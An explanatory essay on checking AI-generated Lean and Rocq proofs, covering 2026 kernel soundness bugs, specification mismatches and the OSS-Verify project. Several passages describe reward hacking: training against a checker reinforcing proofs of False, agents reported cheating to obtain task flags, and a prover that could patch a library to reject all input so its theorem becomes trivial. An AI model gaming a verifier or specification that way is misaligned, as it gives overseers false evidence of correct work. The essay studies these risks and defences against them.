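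A verifier's soundness depends on its trusted base. In a proof assistant, the most exposed part of that base is the kernel. If the kernel omits a check, someone may be able to prove a false theorem.

The kernel also implements a logical theory, which could be inconsistent and so allow a proof of anything. Kang and Kim add that people must settle the theory before choosing the statement, since otherwise they could add whatever axiom the proof needs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives some reassurance about Lean's theory, a version of the calculus of inductive constructions. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate ordinary set theory into this calculus, and how to translate one version of the calculus into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction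 in the extended set theory, where mathematicians have long looked for one.

The kernel is itself a compiled program, so the trusted base includes the compiler and the runtime, the supporting software that a compiled program uses as it runs. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, someone who only wants to trust a proof has to trust the kernel that checked it. Someone who runs a verified program has to trust the compiler too. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes a test of a compression program whose Lean proof shows that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times and found a bug in the Lean runtime. The theorem was still true, but it didn't cover the runtime.

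The remaining source of error is hardware, since a faulty memory chip could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance. This is the smallest concern, because a fault is unlikely to produce exactly that change and far less likely to repeat it on another computer.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception. Both Lean's official kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted the disproof.

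The disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel was missing a check on one kind of definition. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

Two independent checkers accepted the same false proof because of two unrelated bugs. Nanoda performed the check missing from the kernel but lacked a different one. Its developers had fixed this a week before the kernel bug was discovered, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

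Lean's release notes (2026) describe another bug from the same month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a model specialized in cybersecurity to find several more programming mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of these, but Lean later fixed another kernel bug that had let a false proof past both Lean and nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The bug was in Lean's basic text-handling code, outside the kernel, and the researchers came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

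De Moura notes that only code that sends definitions straight to the kernel can trigger the bugs in his postmortem. If someone writes the same definition in ordinary Lean, an earlier stage catches the error, so a person trying to prove a theorem is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident. De Moura rejects suggestions to restrict that kind of code because an attacker could skip the earlier stages anyway by writing the compiled file directly, so the kernel has to catch the error itself.

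The formula for precision also shows why there was reason to doubt the Collatz disproof before anyone found the bug. If the conjecture is true, p is zero for a disproof, and a kernel can accept one only if it exploits a fault. When a checker accepts a proof of something that nearly all the evidence contradicts, people should examine the checker first.

### Why optimizing against a checker finds its faults

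For a formal verifier, f depends on the candidate, so it can't be a fixed number like the 1% in the example. It is practically zero for ordinary mistakes and one for a candidate that exploits a bug in the verifier. The risk therefore depends on how often the generator produces such candidates, and searching or training against the verifier can make them more common.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 theorem statements and rewards every accepted proof. A genuine proof earns one reward, but a proof of False, if the checker accepts it, can earn all 1,000, because every statement follows from False, including any that are false or far too hard for the model. If the model finds such a proof, training will reinforce it much more strongly than any real mathematical technique. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the reward depends on whether the checker accepts a proof,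 even when the proof is wrong.

A search without training has the same tendency in a milder form. It will probably find a genuine proof first if the statement is true and easy, but if the statement is false, the search can succeed only through an exploit, so the results of the longest searches deserve the most suspicion.

So far, this risk is mostly hypothetical for proof assistants. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, and that the apparent exceptions were publicity stunts. With weaker checks, cheating is well documented. In the July incident at OpenAI, the agents had to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that counts as evidence that a task was completed. Kang and Kim cite OpenAI's report that most of the agents had already obtained theirs by cheating. Models now find kernel bugs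 when asked, so it would be unwise to rely on them not to do so on their own.

### Defences

Lean can accept an unproved theorem even when the verifier has no bug. Users can write a placeholder, `sorry`, where a proof is missing, or declare new axioms, including one that simply asserts the theorem. The simplest defence is to run the command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which also shows any placeholder. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. One says that logically equivalent statements are equal, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same.

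But a malicious file could tamper with the program that prints the list. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the tool comparator guards against this by separating the steps. Someone who trusts neither the proof nor its author first writes a short "challenge" file containing only the statement. Comparator builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, exports both as plain data, and confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the exported proof through the kernel again. This would have stopped the bug that Hulin found but not the one behind the Collatz disproof, because that proof survived the export.

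A second kernel helps against such bugs. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubted this after the Collatz episode, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He compared storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs Selsam found. This is a fair answer to Paulson, though Selsam was looking for bugs and nobody had been relying on the false proofs.

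Two kernels can miss the same errors, just as two judges can. Lean4lean, another checker, copies how the official kernel handles the definitions involved in the Collatz bug, and it had the same bug. A second kernel is most useful when different people have written it in a different way.

Paulson also argues that the kernel should be small, and that systems which store whole proofs tend to put too much into it. Lean's developers are simplifying their kernel, and Breitner has written a tool that rebuilds the complicated kinds of definition out of five basic ones, so that a checker needs less code to handle them.

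The most ambitious defence is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that an effort to verify parts of Lean's kernel exposed a soundness bug. In October 2026, de Moura, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts is true under an interpretation in set theory. The proposition False is not true under any such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it if that set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

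This leaves two gaps. The first is Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche and could have accepted a faulty one because of a bug. That would matter only if con-leche also had a bug that the faulty proof concealed. The second is the compiler and runtime used to build con-leche. To guard against faults in those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would then have to get past two different compilers and runtimes.

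These defences are becoming harder to apply because proofs are growing. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current way of exporting a proof to outside checkers does not work at that size, and Lean's developers are working on formats that would let a checker examine only what has changed.

### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

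Eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Buzzard had published on Xena a sequence of four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially an AI-generated one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

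The Lean and Mathlib communities went through the same four questions when they certified the proof. The first was easy because the statement was already in Mathlib.

The second required compiling all 175,187 files of the code. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled them without errors on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. An altered copy could have defined the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, in a way that made the hypothesis easier to prove.

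The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still contained the fault that Trail of Bits had used for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a successful build could not by itself rule out a similar trick.

Answering the third question meant comparing statements and auditing axioms. The tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, which they took from a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Sutherland's audit showed that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms, so it contains no placeholders or added assumptions.

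For the fourth question, people exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte file of plain data and gave it to several checkers. Nanoda, which is written in Rust and does not run Lean's text-handling code, accepted it. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean accepted every compiled file, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on computation steps.

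At first, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it uses a kind of definition they did not support. A sound but incomplete verifier should behave this way. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition, and by the next day the communities listed con-ron and Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

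*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein searched Alpöge's published files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, compiled them, listed the axioms, and ran the result through Lean's kernel and nanoda. All the checks succeeded. The communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five main theorems, which include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

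Claude found the proof with Alpöge, wrote con-leche, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. Relying on Claude's opinion would therefore be a serious weakness, but the verdict rests on programs that anyone can rerun on a file with a published fingerprint, and Claude did not write nanoda or the official kernel. The dozens of people who compiled the code all got the same export file. A false proof could have passed only if several differently written kernels all had faults that let it through, including one with a proof that it has no such fault, or if set theory itself were inconsistent. Such an inconsistency would undermine much of mathematics along with this proof.

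On the day of the release, a mathematician also posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, with no formal version. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. They had to study the argument to find them, which nobody had to do to check Alpöge's proof.

On 25 November, the GitHub user lsernau posted *grh-lean*, a version of the proof with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too. A short proof needs these checks as much as a long one, since an exploit can fit in a few lines. But a person could read 76,000 lines. At five seconds a line, that would take about thirteen working days, compared with almost twelve years for the original.

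## Whether the specification says what was wanted

Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The Lean version makes the same claim about all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the claim is false. Lean still compiles the two lines because they only define a statement, and a false statement can be well formed.

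A mistake that makes the formal statement false would soon be caught, because no proof of the statement could compile and a generator that tried to settle it would soon prove the opposite. The dangerous mistakes leave a statement that is true but isn't the one people wanted. A correct proof of such a statement passes every mechanical check, however many kernels examine it, so somebody has to read the statement to catch the mistake.

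In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) describes a case from a project on the prime number theorem. (Autoformalization means having an AI system translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language.) GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean. Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. The translation compiled and looked right to Tao, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly proved it. After someone pointed out the mistake, Tao approved a corrected statement, which then needed a new proof.

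Tao notes that an AI tool may not notice, as a person might, that a result is suspiciously easy to prove. He also expected that someone would eventually have found the mistake when they tried to use the inequality later in the project and saw it was not the one they needed. This check works for a project's intermediate results but not for its final theorem, which no later step uses.

### How much people may have to read

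The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, but other statements need a lot of new code. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which does not yet have all the necessary definitions.

The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, is a similar case. The roughly 5,600 lines of definitions mentioned earlier are a small part of the more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code that the statement's file imports. The definitions include those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no general family.

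Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable because the theorem is that a certain list of groups is complete. If a definition accidentally described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the proof is only evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false. If one entry accidentally covered far more groups than it should, the list would still be complete, and the theorem would be easier to prove.

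The mismatches in OpenAI's October 2026 release were much plainer. For around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. It had only published the code alongside the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished at the time. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement.

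That code is in a folder of challenge files for comparator, the tool that checks that a proof proves exactly the statement in a given file. Comparator could correctly accept the proof of the corollary, but it cannot detect that readers of the paper expected a different theorem.

Buzzard writes that he has no reason to expect problems with the other 250 or so results, but as of mid-November nobody had gone through them systematically. Most would not take an expert long, since a mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with an informal one easily.

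### When the Lean proof does not follow the paper

Even if the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not support the argument in the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

ChatGPT was given a faulty proof of a true claim, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorization p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the right side is −1 while p(0) is 1. When told to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. That proof establishes the theorem, but it is not a translation of the faulty argument the model was given.

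The software accepts any candidate that proves the statement, and the written proof is only a guide. So when the generator reaches a step in that proof that is wrong or hard to formalize, it can still succeed by proving something else that leads to the same conclusion.

The article's main example is much larger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and in September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time. OpenAI published a long paper for human readers, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ.

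One difference is in a lemma about an equation Nφ = F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. F is a given smooth function, N takes the rate of change in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The two versions of the lemma are

paper: size of the first m derivatives of φ ≤ C × size of the first m + 4 derivatives of F

Lean: size of the first m derivatives of φ ≤ K × size of the first m + 5 derivatives of F

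where C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it needs to know more about F to reach the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers. In the paper's argument, the terms shrink like 1/r³, where r is the distance of the pair from (0, 0). In the Lean proof they shrink like 1/r⁴, which requires one more derivative of F. The number of pairs at a distance of about r is proportional to r, so together they contribute roughly 1/r² in the paper and 1/r³ in Lean, and both give a finite sum. The paper's stronger bound therefore appears to be correct, but a mathematician who wants to use it cannot cite the Lean proof as evidence for it.

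The other difference is in a bound on the fluid's pressure, which is part of a proof that two solutions must be identical. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators and arrives at a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The generator probably used the simpler fact because it is easier to prove from scratch.

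None of this casts doubt on the blow-up. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is right. They argue that nobody should infer from the Lean proof that the paper is right, and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They are right, and Buzzard's advice is compatible with this because his four questions concern the formal statement and its formal proof, not whether that proof follows the paper.

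Once those four questions have been answered, someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up can rely on the Lean proof. Understanding why they blow up requires reading the paper, and no machine has checked every step of it. Bastounis and colleagues add that problems like the Riemann hypothesis are of interest partly because the ideas in their proofs may be useful elsewhere. If people believed a wrong paper because of a correct Lean proof, they would have false ideas to build on.

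One remedy is to translate the finished Lean proof back into English and publish that. Bastounis and colleagues object that people would then have to check the new translation, which is just as hard. The translation would still be an improvement, because it would describe an argument known to work, and readers could look up any strange step in the Lean code.

### Whether any translator can always be faithful

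Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. In their example, a textbook takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if there is such an n. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A careless translator can still produce Lean code that compiles, by using Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. This function returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms a fact about a number the textbook never defined.

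To handle every such polynomial correctly, a translator would have to determine whether there is at least one n for which every choice of x₁, …, x_k fails. This is harder than the Sigma-1 and Pi-1 claims described earlier because it puts an "at least one" in front of an "every". When k is 9 or more, no algorithm can decide it for every polynomial, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues can make the task harder without limit by alternating "at least one" and "every" more times.

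The result rules out a translator that can always determine whether a passage makes sense, but human mathematicians cannot always determine this either. A translator could treat the existence of n as a separate claim and leave the passage untranslated until it has a proof. It would leave some meaningful passages untranslated, just as a sound verifier rejects some correct programs, but it would not invent a value for r. Bastounis and colleagues also say that a faithful translator must sometimes refrain from translating.

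A better reason for caution is that people keep finding mistakes in practice that have nothing to do with undecidability, such as rounding 3/2 down to 1. A much worse case came in the spring of 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Another reader found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations' faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

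Meta's failure is more serious than the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof, because the statements themselves were wrong. Lean experts found the errors quickly, which suggests that reading statements works when qualified people do it. But as of mid-November, they had not yet systematically read the statements in OpenAI's October release.

### A loophole in the official problem

A perfect translation into a formal specification can reproduce a flaw in the original statement. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI unambiguously solved the problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, but that many experts had wanted a different problem solved.

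The equations can include an external force, such as gravity. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. But the official wording, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows a solution that uses a force, and OpenAI's proof depends on a carefully contrived one. The paper's abstract does not mention the force, but it says that the fluid starts from rest, and a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it. Less than two weeks later, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the main problem remains unsettled even though the Clay problem is settled.

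Howlett describes this as a loophole that the model found and exploited, which is a little unfair to the model and to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing the approach. Córdoba defends including a force because every real fluid is subject to one. Experts can therefore disagree about what the problem was meant to be, and no formal statement will satisfy all of them. A faithful Lean version of Fefferman's wording would have the same loophole, even though that wording had been public for 26 years and mathematicians had strong reasons to read it closely.

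### Programs that meet the specification and do nothing

Requests for software are usually far less precise than a Clay problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has its own specification, and a program can be proved to meet one when the user wanted the other.

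A more common mistake is a specification that permits too much. The ordering condition for the sorting function, without the permutation condition, accepts a program that returns the empty list for every input, since the empty list is in order. This mistake can be hard to see. Lahiri discusses a Dafny specification for a method that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires that

- every element of the result is in both lists, and
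- no element occurs in the result twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But the empty list satisfies it whatever the two input lists contain, because the specification never requires the result to include anything. Fixing it means changing the first condition to require that an element is in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists.

Lahiri's specification for the second reading of "remove duplicates" also permits wrong results. It requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. For the list above, [4, 4, 3, 1] meets both conditions, although it has the wrong order and contains a new duplicate. If a specialist's two-line illustration can have this flaw, people who rely on checked code should expect it in longer specifications.

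Real verified systems can also have specifications that allow incorrect programs. IronFleet is a distributed system, one that runs on several computers, and its developers proved it correct in Dafny. It was supposed to carry out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the faulty version still passed verification. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten bugs in the specifications of six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

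### Comparing descriptions and asking the user

One way to look for mistakes in a specification is to write down the same intention several times and compare the versions. Clover, a system that Chuyue Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a program, its formal specification and a description in English. A verifier can check by proof whether the program meets the specification. Comparing either of them with the English takes judgement, and in practice a language model does it.

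Comparing the program, the specification and the explanation catches a slip in one of them, such as a missing condition, but it is much less useful against a misunderstanding. If a model interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number, all three can reflect that reading. They will agree, and a user who meant something else will still get the wrong program.

For this reason Lahiri calls the user the only "oracle" for whether a specification is correct. Intent formalization, his name for turning what a user means into something a machine can check, tries to make good use of the user's limited time. The result need not be a complete specification. It can be a single test, a condition that the program checks as it runs, or a full set of postconditions for a verifier such as Dafny. (Some projects have also used a library's existing fuzz tests, which run it on random inputs, as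 specifications.)

TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs, then looks for an input on which they disagree. It shows the user that input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. If the task is to find the common elements of two lists, it might propose [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that gives this output. Users do not need to read any formal language. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, though the study was small and the problems were short.

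However, it can only generate questions about differences between the candidates the model produced. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, it won't generate a question about that choice. Lahiri also points out that sampling enough programs takes a lot of computation for larger pieces of code.

Examples can also test a specification before anyone has written a program. The specification should accept the right output for each example and reject altered versions of it. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the faulty specification above correctly accepts [2, 3], but it also accepts [2] and the empty list. Lahiri reports that an automated version of this test found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

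Some specifications are so complete that software can generate the program from them. 3DGen used language models to translate the written standards for 20 network formats into a special-purpose language. A verified compiler then turned these translations into programs that read data in those formats. This removes the need to prove each program correct separately, but any mistake in translating a standard carries over into the program. 3DGen generates tests to find such mistakes, but the tests can miss some.

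### Measuring what a specification leaves open

A proof can show whether a specification permits too much. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. The sorting specification for lists of numbers is strong, because there is only one way to put such a list in order. It would be weak if it required only that the output be in order.

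To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a method that runs the original method twice on the same input, and has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only a method's postcondition when checking a call to it, as in the earlier example of Abs, so the proof can't rely on the fact that both calls run the same code. If the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, the first result could be 3 and the second 5, and the proof fails. It succeeds only if the postcondition allows only one result for each input.

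If this fails, DafnyCert tries to prove that the specification is weak. It makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that still pass verification, and runs them on many inputs until one version's output differs from the original's. One method in the tests was supposed to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification required only that the answer be at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, while an altered version that always returns 0 also passes verification.

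Either way, the user gets a certificate that a separate program can check with Dafny, so they don't have to trust the tool that found it, just as they don't have to trust a generator whose proofs are checked by a kernel.

Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. DafnyCert produced certificates for 91.3% of them automatically, and the rest took additional work. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. One of the benchmarks had a language model deliberately write a weak specification for every problem, so the 85% share of weak specifications can't be taken as the rate for specifications in general.

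The existing labels for the larger benchmark came from a language model. Among its files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. Human reviewers labelled the smaller benchmark much more accurately, but 19 of the 185 specifications they considered strong were also weak. An error rate of about one in ten on short exercises is concerning if people are meant to read the specification instead of the code.

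In a sample of 431 weak specifications, about 69% accepted a program that ignored its input and returned default values. This crude test would be worth running on every new specification before using a generator to search for a program that meets it. Given a specification that fails the test, a generator might well find that program first, since it is the easiest to prove correct.

A strong specification can still be wrong. One that requires a list of zeros of the same length as the input is strong but useless for sorting. Silva and colleagues found a specification that allowed only one behaviour, but not the one in the task's description. A weak specification, on the other hand, may be what people want. Lahiri's corrected specification for common elements leaves their order open, which may not matter to a user. The definition also doesn't cover speed or memory, so a strong specification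 can still accept a program that is too slow to use.

A certificate of weakness is still a good starting point for asking users what they want, because it contains an input and two different outputs that the specification allows. A user who could not read the specification could say whether the answer for the ladder should be 462 or 0, or whether [2, 3] and [3, 2] are equally good. Combining DafnyCert's search with TiCoder's questions in this way would also find ambiguities that TiCoder misses when all its candidates agree, because DafnyCert searches for other programs that the specification allows, including ones a model would not have written.

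### Advice and prose

Most of what people ask language models for has no complete specification. A user who asks whether to change jobs, or wants a kind letter to a grieving friend, could not write down a formula that a good answer must satisfy, and two sensible people might disagree about which answer is better. (Whether a plan would cause harm in the physical world is hard to specify for a further reason, since it depends on how the world responds.)

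Such answers often contain claims that a machine can check. Suppose a model advises someone to save $200 at the end of each month for ten years, and says that at 4% annual interest, added monthly, this will grow to about $29,450. The amount after n months at a monthly rate i is

200 × ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1) / i

With i = 0.04/12 and n = 120, this gives about $29,450, so the arithmetic is right. A program can check this, and also whether the monthly payments fit within a budget the user has entered. It cannot check whether 4% is a realistic rate unless someone defines "realistic". If the user has credit card debt at 20%, the advice is probably bad even though every calculation in it is correct.

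The same applies to a summary of a report. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the report word for word, each figure matches the original table, and the dates are in the right order. These checks catch some errors that a tired reader would miss in a model's fluent text. Someone still has to identify the claims and put them into a form the program can check. If a language model does this, it may make the same kind of mistake as the model that turned n^(3/2) into n.

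Partial checks also permit too much. A summary with no quotations, figures or dates passes all three checks, and so does an empty page. People could require a minimum number of figures, but a model could meet that requirement with unimportant ones. They want the summary to include what matters to its reader, and they have to read it to find out whether it does.

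## Machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude in a project called OSS-Verify to prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries never crash on any input below a certain size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that people urgently need ways to prove that code has no bugs, because AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough.

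Someone still has to specify what each library should do, and writing 123 specifications by hand would take experts a long time. The project avoided this by using the libraries' existing tests.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Each project supplies a fuzz harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The harness for an image library, for example, might treat the bytes as an image file.

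A harness determines which code runs, and a crash counts as a failure, so it can also serve as a specification. A fuzzer can show only that the program survived the inputs it tried, but a theorem can cover all of them. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique of the project from the National University of Singapore, describe how OSS-Verify gets from one to the other:

1. The software compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. If the code is in C or C++, the compiler adds checks that stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the language leaves undefined. Such errors might otherwise corrupt data silently, and the checks turn them into crashes.
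2. It combines this program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, the statement is false. Claude then patches the library, the software generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

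The full statement is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions (conditions the code checks as it runs). This must hold however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory. The 64 MB limit is adjustable, but raising it requires a new proof.

Some harnesses compress the input, decompress it, and deliberately crash if the result differs from the original. A proof that such a harness never crashes also proves that compression loses no data.

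Because the theorem is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the same method also works for many programming languages and even for handwritten machine code.

Theorem had already developed the idea of generating specifications automatically. Its *lf-lean* describes generators that cover a whole class of tasks, so checking one more task takes no additional human effort. In OSS-Verify, people have to get the machine models and the translation right only once, and every fuzz harness then yields a theorem.

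### What Claude proved and found

The project covered 239 entry points, the functions where a fuzzer starts, in the 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a report from a Russian technology news site, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

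Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

Two further experiments covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard version of Python. The proof relies on a formal specification of those rules, which could be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences were known edge cases. Tests like this complement a proof because they compare the specification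 with the software it is supposed to describe.

Cost is still an obstacle to making this routine. Lim and colleagues list two ways to reduce it: using fewer tokens per proof, and reusing proofs when several libraries depend on the same code. However, Theorem found that AI was improving at verified software engineering faster than expected, and that its performance there seemed to be catching up with its performance on ordinary programming.

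### What people still have to check

At five seconds a line, one person would need about 125 years of full-time work to read all the proofs. Nobody has to, as long as three other things are right:

- The harness and the theorem must express what people mean by correct.
- The models must match how real processors and Linux behave.
- Rocq must be sound, and the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on must work properly.

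The last of these is the same for any Rocq proof. The models matter more here because all 239 proofs share them. A mistake in the description of one RISC-V instruction could undermine every proof about a program that uses that instruction. But people can check a model very carefully if they only have to check it once.

The patches also need attention because they let the generator change the program its theorem is about. Suppose Claude is struggling to prove that an image library never crashes. It could patch the library to reject every image immediately. The patched library would never crash, the new theorem would be easy to prove, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

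To discourage this, OSS-Verify penalizes patches, gives Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs all patches for auditing. If Claude proves that a patch changes the program's behaviour only for images wider than a million pixels, the patch can't be making the program reject every input. The kernel checks this proof too. The penalty is weaker than the extra credit, since it only makes cheating less attractive. Somebody still has to read the patches, which is a lot of work with hundreds of bugs, but far less than reading the proofs.

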